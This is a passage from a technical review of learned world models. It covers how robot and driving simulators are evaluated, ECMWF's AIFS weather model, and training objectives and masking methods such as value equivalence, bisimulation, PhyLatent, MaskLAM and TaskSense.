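The models rank in the same order in both columns, but an engineer would draw opposite conclusions from the two about whether Ctrl-World can replace the simulator. One possible reason is the choice of policies. WorldArena used five versions of one policy that differ in ability, and large differences are easier to detect than small ones. Zhang and colleagues used three versions of that policy and two unrelated ones. They also calculated a correlation for each of 20 tasks and then averaged the results, so errors on different tasks couldn't cancel out. The two studies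 may also have adapted the models differently, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the policies differed.

A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly and still be wrong about why the policy fails. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of its RoboTwin attempts and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would try to fix the robot's placing when the main problem was its grasping.

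World models can also miss the point at which a policy stops working. When the researchers turned a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees, one policy's success rate in RoboTwin fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the models underestimated the size of the change in 95% of comparisons. Some underestimation was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen pairs with large changes. But the models' average errors were 46 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of change, compared with 2 points or less when RoboTwin itself was rerun.

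Zhang and colleagues used a real robot, the humanoid G1, to study where policies fail. The robot tried to sweep up trash and collect clothes, with four policies for each task and 50 attempts per policy. For each stage of a task, they correlated the policies' real failure rates with their failure rates in each of six world models. The average correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.48, and no model reached 0.2 on both tasks. Correlations across only four policies are unreliable, so these results are better evidence of inconsistency than of any one model's quality.

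### From plausible videos to better decisions

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often support strong claims about world models with weak evidence. They sort the evidence into eight levels by how directly it shows that a model helps an agent make decisions.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the video look real? | People rate its realism |
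| 1 | Does it match a recorded future? | Physics-IQ's filmed experiments |
| 2 | Does it fit the instruction? | The robot reaches for the requested cup |
| 3 | Is it physically plausible? | Objects don't vanish |
| 4 | Do different actions have the right effects? | A badly aimed grasp misses |
| 5 | Does the model predict success or reward? | It shows correctly whether the cup ends up in the box |
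| 6 | Does it rank policies correctly? | Simulated and real success rates agree |
| 7 | Does using it improve decisions? | A robot that plans with it succeeds more often |

The first four levels concern the quality of the prediction, and level 4 is the first to test what an agent's actions change. A model could reach level 3 by generating a plausible grasp every time, whatever the commands. WorldOracle covers part of level 4 because it includes commands that led to failure. But it has only one command sequence per starting image, so it doesn't directly test how a prediction changes when only the commands change.

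A model doesn't have to pass every lower level to be useful. V-JEPA 2 generates no video, but robots have used it to plan. Yu and colleagues accept that visual quality may correlate with usefulness in some settings, and that it is the right thing to measure if the purpose is to make videos. They object to treating high visual quality as proof that a robot can rely on the model.

A model that ranks existing policies well may still fail at level 7. Training a policy inside a model means searching for behaviour that the model scores highly, and this search can find behaviour that works only because of the model's errors. If the model shows sloppy grasps succeeding, for example, the policy has no reason to learn careful ones. Yu and colleagues propose measuring this with an exploitability gap:

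exploitability gap = score of the trained policy in the model − its score in the real environment

In an extreme example from 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs inside a model of a video game and scored it by the number of time steps it survived. When the model's predictions contained very little randomness, its monsters failed to shoot, so the controller never learned to dodge. It averaged 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game. Making the predictions more random made the model harder, which lowered the average there to 918, but training in it raised the average in the real game to 1,092.

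Level 7 provides the most direct evidence, but its results can be hard to explain. If a robot improves after training inside a model, the cause might be the model, the method of judging success or the training algorithm. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results from levels 4 to 6 as well.

### Simulated roads

The robotaxi company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's interactive video generator, and produces both camera images and lidar readings, which are distances measured with laser light. According to Waymo's announcement, engineers can change how the simulated car drives, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or set the weather and time of day by describing them in words. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. Waymo aims to test its driving software in situations too rare or dangerous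 to stage, such as meeting a tornado or an elephant.

The announcement relies on example videos and gives no figures for how closely the simulations match real drives. It compares the model with simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images, which break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. Waymo states that its model remains realistic in such cases. This is mainly evidence for level 0 of the eight levels. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by then, but that record is evidence about the driving software and doesn't establish how accurate the simulator is.

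Realism isn't a reliable substitute for testing the effects of actions. When researchers compared two other driving models, the one with better visual quality was worse at following the car's actions.

Waymo could test its model on recorded drives by giving it the car's actual steering and braking, then comparing the predicted positions of nearby vehicles with the real ones. This would be useful evidence about ordinary traffic but much weaker evidence about tornadoes and elephants, because there are hardly any recordings of them.

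### Weather forecasts

Learned weather models are the most regularly tested. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), as part of its official service since February 2025. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts from slightly different starting points to show the range of possible weather. Both run alongside the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physics-based model.

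When the AIFS entered service, ECMWF reported that it outperformed leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. This result is much stronger than any available for robots or cars, because the learned model was tested against a mature physical one under working conditions.

Several things make this success easier to achieve with weather. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which ECMWF trained the AIFS, describes the whole atmosphere hour by hour over decades. The robot models in WorldOracle had only 30 hours of video of the AgiBot G2 at work, though they were pretrained on far more video. ERA5 also lists temperatures, winds and pressures, so the network doesn't have to infer them from images, as a robot model has to infer the weight of a cup. A forecaster's decisions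 don't affect the weather, so the AIFS never has to predict the effects of actions that nobody has tried.

Checking is also easier, because forecasters can soon compare each forecast with readings from ground stations, balloons and satellites. They can also check probabilities. If they give a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them. The video generators in PAWBench lacked this kind of accuracy. Each new forecast starts from an updated estimate of the current weather, so errors from old forecasts don't keep accumulating.

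The AIFS misses small features because its grid points are about 30 km apart, compared with about 9 km in the IFS. The original version also tends to blur forecasts several days ahead, because its training minimises squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town with winds of 40 m/s or to miss it and leave the air still. A forecast of 40 m/s has a squared error of either 0 or 1,600, which averages 800. A forecast of 20 m/s always has a squared error of 400, so training favours it even though 20 m/s is not one of the possible outcomes. For the ensemble version, ECMWF used a training objective that scores the spread of the forecasts as well as their accuracy, which reduces the blurring.

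Learned models also have difficulty forecasting record-breaking weather. In 2025 a team including Erich Fischer and Sebastian Engelke compared ECMWF's physics-based forecasts with those of three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The physics-based forecasts had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models tended to predict temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. The team did not test the AIFS. The findings are consistent with the experiment in which FourCastNet could not forecast the strongest cyclones after researchers removed such storms from its training data.

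The AIFS also depends on physics-based models. ECMWF used one to produce ERA5, and it still uses the IFS to combine the latest observations into the starting point for each AIFS forecast.

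## Shaping a model through what it is trained to predict

ECMWF reduced the blur in its ensemble forecasts by changing the training objective. The objective can also determine whether a network represents a quantity at all. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in PokeWorld, a simulated arena in which a robot finger pushes a single object.

The objects look identical, but their mass, drag and contact stiffness change between episodes. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, and mass determines how much speed it gains from a push. Stiffness determines how sharply the force on the finger rises at contact but hardly affects the object's motion. The simulator's contact law implies that, in a brief collision without damping, a 12-fold increase in stiffness, from its lowest value to its highest, multiplies the peak force by about 2.7 but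 transfers the same momentum.

### Touch as an input and as a target

The networks in this experiment are small JEPAs, built much like LeWorldModel. They all receive greyscale images and the commands sent to the finger, and they all predict future latent states. Some also receive readings of the finger's motion (position and velocity) and the force on it. Some have to predict those readings as well. After training, Tan and colleagues fitted weighted-sum probes for the three hidden quantities. The R² values below are for periods that included contact.

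| Extra inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| motion and touch | none | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| none | motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| none | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| none | motion and touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| motion and touch | motion and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The network in the second row received the whole touch signal, yet the probe could not recover stiffness from its latent state. A small neural network used as the probe did no better. The network in the fourth row never received touch but was trained to predict it, and its latent state contained information about stiffness. This information must have come from the images and commands, perhaps from how far the finger sank into the object.

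The squared error explains the difference. As in the blurred weather forecasts, it is lowest on average when the network predicts the average outcome, so keeping a quantity in the latent state reduces the error only if the quantity changes that average. Suppose a soft object pushes back with a peak force of 10 N and a stiff one with 27 N, and both end up in the same place. A network that predicts only where the object goes can ignore stiffness without increasing its error. If it also has to predict the peak force and can't distinguish the objects, its best prediction is 18.5 N, which has a squared error of about 72 every time.

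Tan and colleagues checked this by changing the weight on moments of contact in the touch objective. As they lowered the weight from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. They trained only one network for each weight, but the steady decline fits the explanation.

The sensor readings contained more information about the hidden quantities than these networks kept. A separate network, trained only to estimate those quantities from the same readings, scored 0.71 for mass, 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness. Also training the world model to predict them raised its scores to 0.73, 0.46 and 0.92 in a single run. Adding such targets is the most direct way to shape a model, but it requires knowing in advance which quantities matter and having a sensor or label for each.

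### Looking further ahead

Two objects that glide at 0.5 and 0.6 units per second move only 0.005 units further apart in one time step of 0.05 seconds. That is about 3% of an object's width, so a network that predicts one step ahead gains little by representing velocity. After 16 steps the difference is 0.08 units, or nearly half an object's width, if we ignore drag.

Tan and colleagues compared networks trained from images alone to predict 1 step ahead with networks trained to predict 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. The effect of adding the longer horizons depended on λ, the weight of the term that prevents collapse. With λ at 0.1, LeWorldModel's usual value, the longer horizons raised the R² for position from 0.05 to 0.90 and for velocity from 0.11 to 0.35. When λ was 0.02, R² rose from 0.85 to 0.99 for position and from 0.30 to 0.64 for velocity.

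Adding horizons also gives prediction more total weight relative to the collapse term, and that alone could have caused the improvement. To check, the researchers trained networks with three copies of the one-step prediction and the same total weight. With λ at 0.1, these reached only 0.34 for position and 0.18 for velocity, so most of the gain came from predicting further ahead. This agrees with the world2vec experiments, in which training on longer rollouts made predictions more consistent.

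The score was only 0.05, although the object was in plain view. Preventing collapse evidently doesn't guarantee that a latent state contains even the position of the only object in the scene.

### Force on a real robot

Tan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with RH20T, a collection of robot recordings that includes camera images, the position of the arm and the force at its wrist. They trained on 2,947 episodes and tested on tasks absent from training.

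| Arm position and force | Current force (R²) | Force 0.4 s ahead (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| neither input nor target | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| target only | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| input only | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| input and target | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| input to an untrained network | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The paper presents this as the same dependence on inputs and targets that it found in simulation, but only half of the pattern held. Giving the model force as an input without training it to predict force failed again. Training it to predict force without that input also failed, although the equivalent had worked in PokeWorld. A small greyscale image may show too little about how hard a gripper is pressing.

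The untrained network scored 0.91 because it passed its force input along almost unchanged. Training on visual targets erased that information, but making force a target preserved it. By Li and colleagues' standard, the current force isn't part of a *learned* world model, since a probe could read it from the input. The future force is better evidence of learning, because training improved on the untrained network's score and matched the 0.46 of a network the researchers had trained specifically for the purpose.

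### Readable but unused, and the reverse

Tan and colleagues tested whether a network also uses the information a probe can read from it. They divided how much the network's forecasts changed with a hidden quantity by how much the true outcomes changed. A ratio of 1 means the forecasts respond to the quantity as strongly as the true outcomes do, and 0 means they don't respond to it at all.

Drag was hard to read from the network that received and predicted everything, with an R² on gliding objects well below the 0.99 that a purpose-built estimator achieved from the same sensors. Yet when the network forecast how far an object would glide in 16 steps, the ratio for drag was 1.04. The network may be extrapolating the slowdown from recent frames without storing drag as a separate number that a weighted sum could find.

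Conversely, hidden quantities could become easier to read from a network that still predicted their effects wrongly. The researchers trained another network with extra targets calculated from the simulator's true state. Just before a push, the R² for mass rose from 0.10 to 0.48, but the ratio for the predicted effect of the push rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the error of that prediction did not improve. For gliding objects, probes could read drag almost perfectly, but the network predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

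Part of the problem was the predictor's training target. Tan and colleagues froze this network and trained new predictors on simulated pushes, scaling the error so that predicting no effect would score 1. A predictor trained to match future latent states had an error of 0.34, which fell only to 0.33 when it was given the true mass, drag and stiffness. One trained to predict how far the push would move the object had an error of 0.19.

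That lower error doesn't prove that the predictor used mass. The same change of target also reduced the error to 0.19 in a network without the extra targets. The ratio for mass in that network was only 0.06, compared with 0.60 in the network that had them. A good probe score and a low average error can both be misleading, so a designer who wants forecasts to depend on mass needs to test for that dependence directly.

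### Keeping what affects the reward

In PokeWorld the researchers chose by hand what the networks should represent. Reinforcement learning can leave that choice to the reward.

Different models can produce the same action values, which was an obstacle for Letcher's group in recovering the environment from an agent's values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) make use of this in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If a planner only uses those values, all such models are equally good for it, and a designer can choose the simplest.

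Their definition uses the Bellman update, a standard step in calculating how good a state is under a policy π:

updated value of s = average of (reward + γ × v(s′))

Here v(s′) is the current value of the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the actions π might choose and the states that might follow. Two models are **value equivalent** for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

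Adding policies or value functions to the sets rules out more models, as adding goals did for Letcher's group. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets include every policy and every value function, only the true model is left. In a finite environment with known rewards, it is enough for the policies to cover every action and for there to be as many independent value functions as states. A designer can therefore move gradually from a narrow abstraction towards a complete model by adding tasks.

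The experiments used a grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and cart-pole, with models deliberately made too small to represent everything. Training for value equivalence led to better policies than training to predict the next state, especially with the smallest models. That makes sense because the less a model can represent, the more it matters which details it leaves out.

MuZero is the best-known system of this type. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it encodes the screen or board as a latent state and then predicts five steps ahead, using the actions that were actually taken. At each step it predicts the immediate reward, the value of the position, and the move that a deeper search would favour. The training objective is the sum of the errors in these predictions and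 a small penalty on large network weights. No term compares the latent state with the real board. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the transition model has no explicit target of its own.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which the earlier program had. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, it performed as well as a search with a perfect simulator, even at ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. In Atari, more search soon stopped helping, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest was because the model was less accurate there.

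He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined the model separately from the rest of the system. They trained MuZero on cart-pole, a simulated moon landing and the Atari game *Breakout*, then used its model to predict the rewards that various policies would earn. The predictions got worse as the policies became less like the ones that had collected the training data, which limited how much planning could improve on MuZero's existing policy. In normal play, MuZero's policy network steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, so MuZero can play well even if the model is inaccurate for unfamiliar ones. TD-MPC2 similarly earned high rewards despite poor long rollouts.

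### When two states count as the same

Value equivalence compares whole models. A **bisimulation metric** compares two states and gives the distance between them in terms of what the agent can earn from each. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, take this definition from earlier work:

d(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of (1 − c) × |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c × W(P(s, a), P(t, a))

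R is the immediate reward, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance, measured by d, that probability has to move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. If each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance d between the two next states.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for driving through a door to its charging dock and nothing for anything else. In state A the door is red, and in state B it is blue. In state C the door is red again, but a small bolt shows that it is locked. The robot can drive forward or wait, and c is 0.9.

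For A and B, driving forward earns the same reward and leads to the same dock, and waiting changes nothing:

forward: 0.1 × |1 − 1| + 0.9 × d(dock, dock) = 0

wait: 0.1 × |0 − 0| + 0.9 × d(A, B)

The distance d(A, B) must equal the larger of 0 and 0.9 × d(A, B). The only solution is 0, so A and B count as the same state even though nearly every pixel of the door differs.

For A and C, driving forward earns 1 in one case and 0 in the other:

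forward: 0.1 × |1 − 0| + 0.9 × d(dock, C) = 0.1

wait: 0.1 × |0 − 0| + 0.9 × d(A, C) = 0.09

The distance is 0.1, although the images differ only by the bolt. The calculation uses d(dock, C) = 0 because neither a robot that has docked nor a robot behind a locked door receives any further reward. This metric therefore does not distinguish success from permanent failure.

Zhang and colleagues train an encoder so that distances between latent states match this kind of metric. Their method, deep bisimulation for control, draws pairs of states i and j from memory and minimises

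(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ × W)²

where z is the latent state, r is the reward and W compares the predicted next latent states. It considers only the actions that the current policy takes, since finding the maximum over all actions is impractical when there are many.

In tests on simulated robots, a method that reconstructs images generally did best against plain backgrounds. When ordinary videos played in the background, the bisimulation method did substantially better than the alternatives. In a highway simulator, it drove an average of 179 m, compared with 123 m for an agent that learned directly from images and 107 m for DeepMDP, which also learns a latent model. However, DeepMDP crashed less violently, and the driving results come from only three training runs.

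An encoder trained for one task may not work for another. One trained for walking also worked when the researchers used it to train a robot to stand or run, since those rewards depend on the same things. Zhang and colleagues point out that it would not work for picking up objects, because a reward for walking does not train the encoder to represent them. The robot with the doors would have the same problem if someone asked it to use only blue ones.

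Rare rewards cause problems even on the original task. Until the robot first reaches the dock, every reward is zero, so an encoder that maps every state to the same latent state satisfies the objective perfectly. Once rewards appear, their influence fades with distance. The corridors leading to doors A and C are 0.09 apart one step before the door, but only about 0.035 apart ten steps before it.

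Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, analyse this collapse and the opposite failure, in which latent states grow without limit. They cap the size of the latent states, reward the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, and add a training term that doesn't depend on reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the fixed balance between present rewards and future states, and let that balance change during training.

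### Keeping what the agent can influence

The additional term that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong use is **inverse dynamics**. A small network h receives two successive latent states and predicts the action that came between them. Training minimises

‖actual action − h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)‖²

If the filmed cart suddenly speeds up to the right, the model can infer a push to the right, whereas a cloud moving past a window behind the cart gives no information about the push. The objective therefore trains the encoder to keep the cart's motion, but not necessarily the cloud. A collapsed encoder fails at this objective because the agent's action can't be inferred from identical latent states. The method also needs no reward, so it can work before the agent has ever succeeded.

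However, some things matter a lot even though the agent can't influence them. When a car steers left, the whole view shifts to the right, so two successive images of an empty road are enough to work out the steering. The speed of an oncoming lorry adds nothing to that prediction, so an encoder trained only on inverse dynamics can drop it. Recordings of a careful driver might partly hide the problem, because the driver brakes when a lorry approaches. The lorry then helps to predict the braking, but only if the movement of the road doesn't already reveal it.

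A reward that penalises collisions would make the lorry matter again. It therefore makes sense to combine the two objectives, as Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong do. Inverse dynamics trains the model to represent the agent's own movements before any reward arrives, and the reward adds whatever else affects success.

Sensorimotor World Models, a recent method by Petr Ivashkov and colleagues, adds inverse dynamics to a JEPA. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared it with LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. Sensorimotor World Models succeeded more often than LeWorldModel at moving a cube with a robot arm (83.7% against 69.7%) and at moving between two rooms (100% against 83.2%). It did about the same on Push-T and worse on Reacher (73.2% against 82.3%). Nothing important moves by itself in these tasks, so they don't test whether the method would fail to represent the lorry.

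### Predicting latent states instead of pixels

Yann LeCun proposed the JEPA in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He argued that a network that must predict every pixel uses capacity on details that are irrelevant or impossible to predict, whereas an encoder can leave them out. Assran and colleagues later illustrated the same argument with blades of grass.

The arithmetic of pixel errors supports his view. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a small ball rolls past patterned wallpaper. Drawing the ball in the wrong place makes 24 pixels wrong by 0.5 each, for a total squared error of 6. Replacing the wallpaper's pattern with a flat colour makes 4,000 pixels wrong by only 0.05 each, for a total of 10. A network that can store only the ball's position or the pattern therefore reduces its error more by storing the pattern.

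An encoder that is free to drop what is hard to predict may drop things that matter. A network that has to reproduce an image of a landed coin must represent which side is up. In a JEPA that trains its encoder and predictor together, the toss adds to the prediction error only if the encoder records the result, so the encoder can avoid that error by ignoring the faces of coins. LeWorldModel's second training term doesn't prevent this, because it requires the latent states to be spread out but doesn't specify what the spread should represent. An encoder could also fail to record whether a robot's grasp slipped, even when that is the outcome the model is needed to predict.

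PokeWorld provides a small test of the two approaches. Tan and colleagues replaced latent prediction with pixel reconstruction in a network that received only images. R² was 0.69 for position and 0.50 for velocity, compared with 0.95 and 0.78 for latent prediction at several horizons. When the networks also received and predicted touch, reconstruction did better for stiffness (0.57 against 0.49) but worse for mass (0.18 against 0.30). They trained each reconstruction network only once, and the scenes had no irrelevant detail, such as wallpaper, to take up the network's capacity. Even so, the results are evidence against a simple rule that either approach preserves more physics.

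### Putting the physics back

Zeng and colleagues looked for the physical information that LeWorldModel loses and designed PhyLatent to restore it. They tested for three failures on the cube task by comparing pairs of situations.

The first test changed only the colours or brightness of the images. This reversed 19.6% of the comparisons that LeWorldModel had got right about which of two scenes was physically closer to a third. The second test used unaltered images, and LeWorldModel placed a physically distant scene nearer than a close one 45.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. The third test compared the results of different actions from the same starting point, and LeWorldModel's predictions put them in the wrong order 14.5% of the time.

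LeWorldModel still succeeded at 69.7% of the cube tasks, although the second figure looks very poor. The physical distance in the test combines the position and angle of the cube with those of the gripper, and a planner may not need the model's distances to reflect all of these in proportion. But such errors can lead the planner to choose a much worse plan. In one case, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its goal when another would have left it 1.5 cm away. Even when the model encoded images of both real outcomes, it scored the worse one as closer to the goal.

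PhyLatent keeps LeWorldModel's objective and adds five terms. The first penalises changes in the latent state when only the colours or lighting change. The second requires a small network to recover the true positions and angles of objects from both encoded and predicted latent states. The third pulls predicted latent states towards those the encoder later computes. The fourth pushes apart the predictions for different actions, and the fifth trains a network to remove noise from future latent states. The additional networks are needed only in training.

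Zeng and colleagues also trained LeWorldModel with only the true positions and angles as extra targets, and compared both versions with Sub-JEPA, which loosens the term that prevents collapse and does not use true positions. These are the success rates.

| Method | Cube | Two rooms | Reacher | Push-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 69.7% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 84.5% | 79.9% |
| LeWorldModel with true-state targets | 80.7% | 96.3% | 67.2% | 82.8% | 81.8% |
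| PhyLatent | 81.7% | 96.8% | 82.2% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Sub-JEPA | 76.8% | 94.2% | 84.8% | 89.5% | 86.3% |

PhyLatent clearly improves on LeWorldModel in two of the four tasks. Most of that gain comes from the true-state targets. Used alone, these targets lower the Reacher score by 15 points, but adding the other terms reverses the drop. Sub-JEPA does almost as well on average without any true positions, so these results are weak evidence that a designer needs to supply them.

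The improvements in the latent state did not reliably improve planning. On Reacher, failures in the second test fell from 47.6% to 33.5%, but planning success stayed the same. On the cube task, removing the term that aligns predicted and encoded states reduced failures in that test from 32.8% to 28.9%, but planning success fell by about two points.

PhyLatent's term that separates actions assumes that different actions lead to different futures, but pushing a cube against a wall gently or firmly may leave it in the same place. PhyLatent still pushes the predictions for those two actions apart, whereas a bisimulation metric would merge the outcomes if they earned the same reward.

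PhyLatent also requires more work from its designer than LeWorldModel. Zeng and colleagues set the weights of the five terms by hand for each task and took the true positions from the simulator. For a real robot, someone would have to decide which positions to measure and then measure them, for example with markers and extra cameras. In the two-room task, the researchers supplied only the agent's position, and success dropped sharply when they changed the background.

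## Shaping a model through its inputs, data and instructions

PhyLatent needed the true positions of objects to keep those positions in the latent state. Without such measurements, a designer may still be able to mark the important part of an image, name the important object in a sentence, or choose the training examples. Each of these methods relies on a person or an automatic rule to judge what is relevant, and that judgement can be wrong.

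### Marking the pixels that count

Most video shows what an agent did but doesn't record its commands. A *latent action model* tries to infer them. In LAPO, which Dominik Schmidt and Minqi Jiang published in 2024, one network compares two frames and compresses the difference into a short list of numbers, the latent action. A second network learns to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the latent action. If only the agent moves, the latent action comes to represent what the agent did. A small set of labelled examples is then enough to translate it into motor commands.

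A moving background spoils this, because the second network has to reproduce the background too. The latent action then fills up with passing cars or camera shake. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, propose a simple remedy called MaskLAM, which ignores all errors outside the agent:

error = (sum of squared errors over the agent's pixels) / (number of the agent's pixels)

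SAM 2.1, a general-purpose network for outlining objects, starts from a box around the agent in the first frame and finds the agent's pixels in every frame. Whoever supplies the box decides what is relevant. In the earlier example of a ball rolling past wallpaper, a mask around the ball would cut the error from the wallpaper from 10 to zero, so storing the pattern would no longer reduce the error.

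The network still receives the whole image, including any objects the agent touches. Deleting the background from the input worked equally well in the tests, probably because the simulated agents moved mostly under their own power. Fechner and colleagues expect a difference in ordinary video, where the motion of a commuter on an escalator, for example, makes little sense without the escalator.

The tests of MaskLAM covered four tasks with simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah, and ten with a robot arm. Distracting videos played in the background, and in the tasks with simulated bodies the camera also shook and colours changed. The table gives each method's performance as a percentage of an expert's.

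| Method | Bodies, plain | Bodies, distractors | Robot arm, plain | Robot arm, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 23.6% | 7.6% | 85.1% | 63.6% |
| LAPO-Slots | 12.6% | 4.5% | 83.3% | 82.7% |
| MaskLAM with SAM masks | 49.3% | 35.8% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| LAOM-Labels | 60.8% | 56.6% | 72.7% | 78.1% |

LAPO-Slots splits the image into objects and masks the input. LAOM-Labels uses 128,000 true actions while learning its latent actions, whereas MaskLAM uses none at that stage. MaskLAM closes the gap to LAOM-Labels on the robot arm, where LAPO-Slots does about as well, but trails LAOM-Labels by 21 percentage points on the bodies with distractors. Fechner and colleagues' conclusion that their mask closes the gap is therefore too broad. MaskLAM's clearest advantage is over plain LAPO. On the robot arm with distractors, MaskLAM came close to its best performance with 2,000 labelled examples,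 while LAPO needed nearly a hundred times as many.

The masks don't have to be precise. Fechner and colleagues shrank or expanded them by up to three pixels, which reduced their overlap with the true outline to as little as 0.4. Probes could still read the true actions better from MaskLAM's latent actions than from those of the other methods that don't use action labels. But these masks were still drawn around the correct object. A box around a second robot in the background would produce latent actions for that robot. And because the mask covers only the agent, the objective doesn't directly train the network to predict whether a cup outside the mask falls over.

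### Learning where to look

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) adds an attention step to DreamerV3 so that the network learns its own mask. It divides each image into 64 squares, and a small network uses the previous latent state to give each square a weight between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the pixels by these weights before passing the image to the encoder, so a square with a low weight is almost black. The decoder has to reconstruct only this darkened image, so the latent state no longer needs to hold the whole background.

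A penalty on the average weight trains the network to hide as much of the image as possible. By itself, this penalty would favour hiding everything, since a black image is easy to reconstruct. TaskSense therefore adds an inverse-dynamics objective, which trains the network to keep the parts that reveal the agent's last action.

Islam and Huber compared the two systems on six simulated tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. In the distracting version, the background changed to a random video frame at every step.

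| Task | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, distracting | DreamerV3, distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah Run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Hopper Hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker Walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker Run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Average | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

TaskSense scored higher than DreamerV3 on every task with distractors, but nearly all of the gain came from three of them. Neither system performed well on Cartpole or Hopper with distractors. Against plain backgrounds, TaskSense scored 250 points lower than DreamerV3 on Walker Run and 130 lower on Cheetah Run, so Islam and Huber are too generous in describing the two as matched there. Attention seems to lower scores when there are no distractors.

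On Cheetah Run, the learned attention focused on the legs and suppressed the torso. This fits the training rule, since the legs reveal the last action better than the torso does. Islam and Huber acknowledge that the parts of an image that reveal an action may not be the parts that matter for long-term reward. The oncoming lorry is an example. TaskSense also sets its weights before it receives the new image, so it could at first miss a lorry that suddenly appears in a dark square.

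### Subtracting what all actions share

A designer can also define relevance as whatever the agent's choice of action changes. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) isolates this part of a prediction by subtracting the average prediction over all possible actions.

Suppose a robot can move 1 cm left or 1 cm right while a ball behind it rolls 3 cm to the right. The latent state mixes the two objects. Its first number is the robot's position plus the ball's, and its second is the robot's position minus the ball's. Counting movement to the right as positive, an accurate model predicts these changes:

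| | Change in first number | Change in second number |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moves left | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Robot moves right | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Average of the two | 3 | −3 |
| Left, minus the average | −1 | −1 |
| Right, minus the average | 1 | 1 |

The ball no longer appears in the last two rows, even though neither number in the latent state represented it separately. It moves the same way under both actions, so it affects only the average.

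Suppose a dog replaces the ball and runs 3 cm in whichever direction the robot goes. Moving left then changes the two numbers by −4 and 2, and moving right changes them by 4 and −2. The average change in each number is zero, so the subtraction removes nothing. The dog's movement remains and is three times as large as the robot's.

The subtraction can also remove part of the agent's own movement. If the robot could only choose between moving 1 cm and 3 cm to the right, subtracting the average of 2 cm would leave −1 cm and 1 cm, as if it had moved 1 cm left or 1 cm right.

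Li and colleagues build this step into a JEPA. With z as the latent state and a as the action, its prediction is

next latent state = B(z) + [Δ(z, a) − average of Δ(z, a′) over the actions a′]

B predicts what would happen on average, and the bracketed term, the *action channel*, represents the difference that the chosen action makes. When actions vary continuously, as with a motor's force, the method averages over 16 sampled actions.

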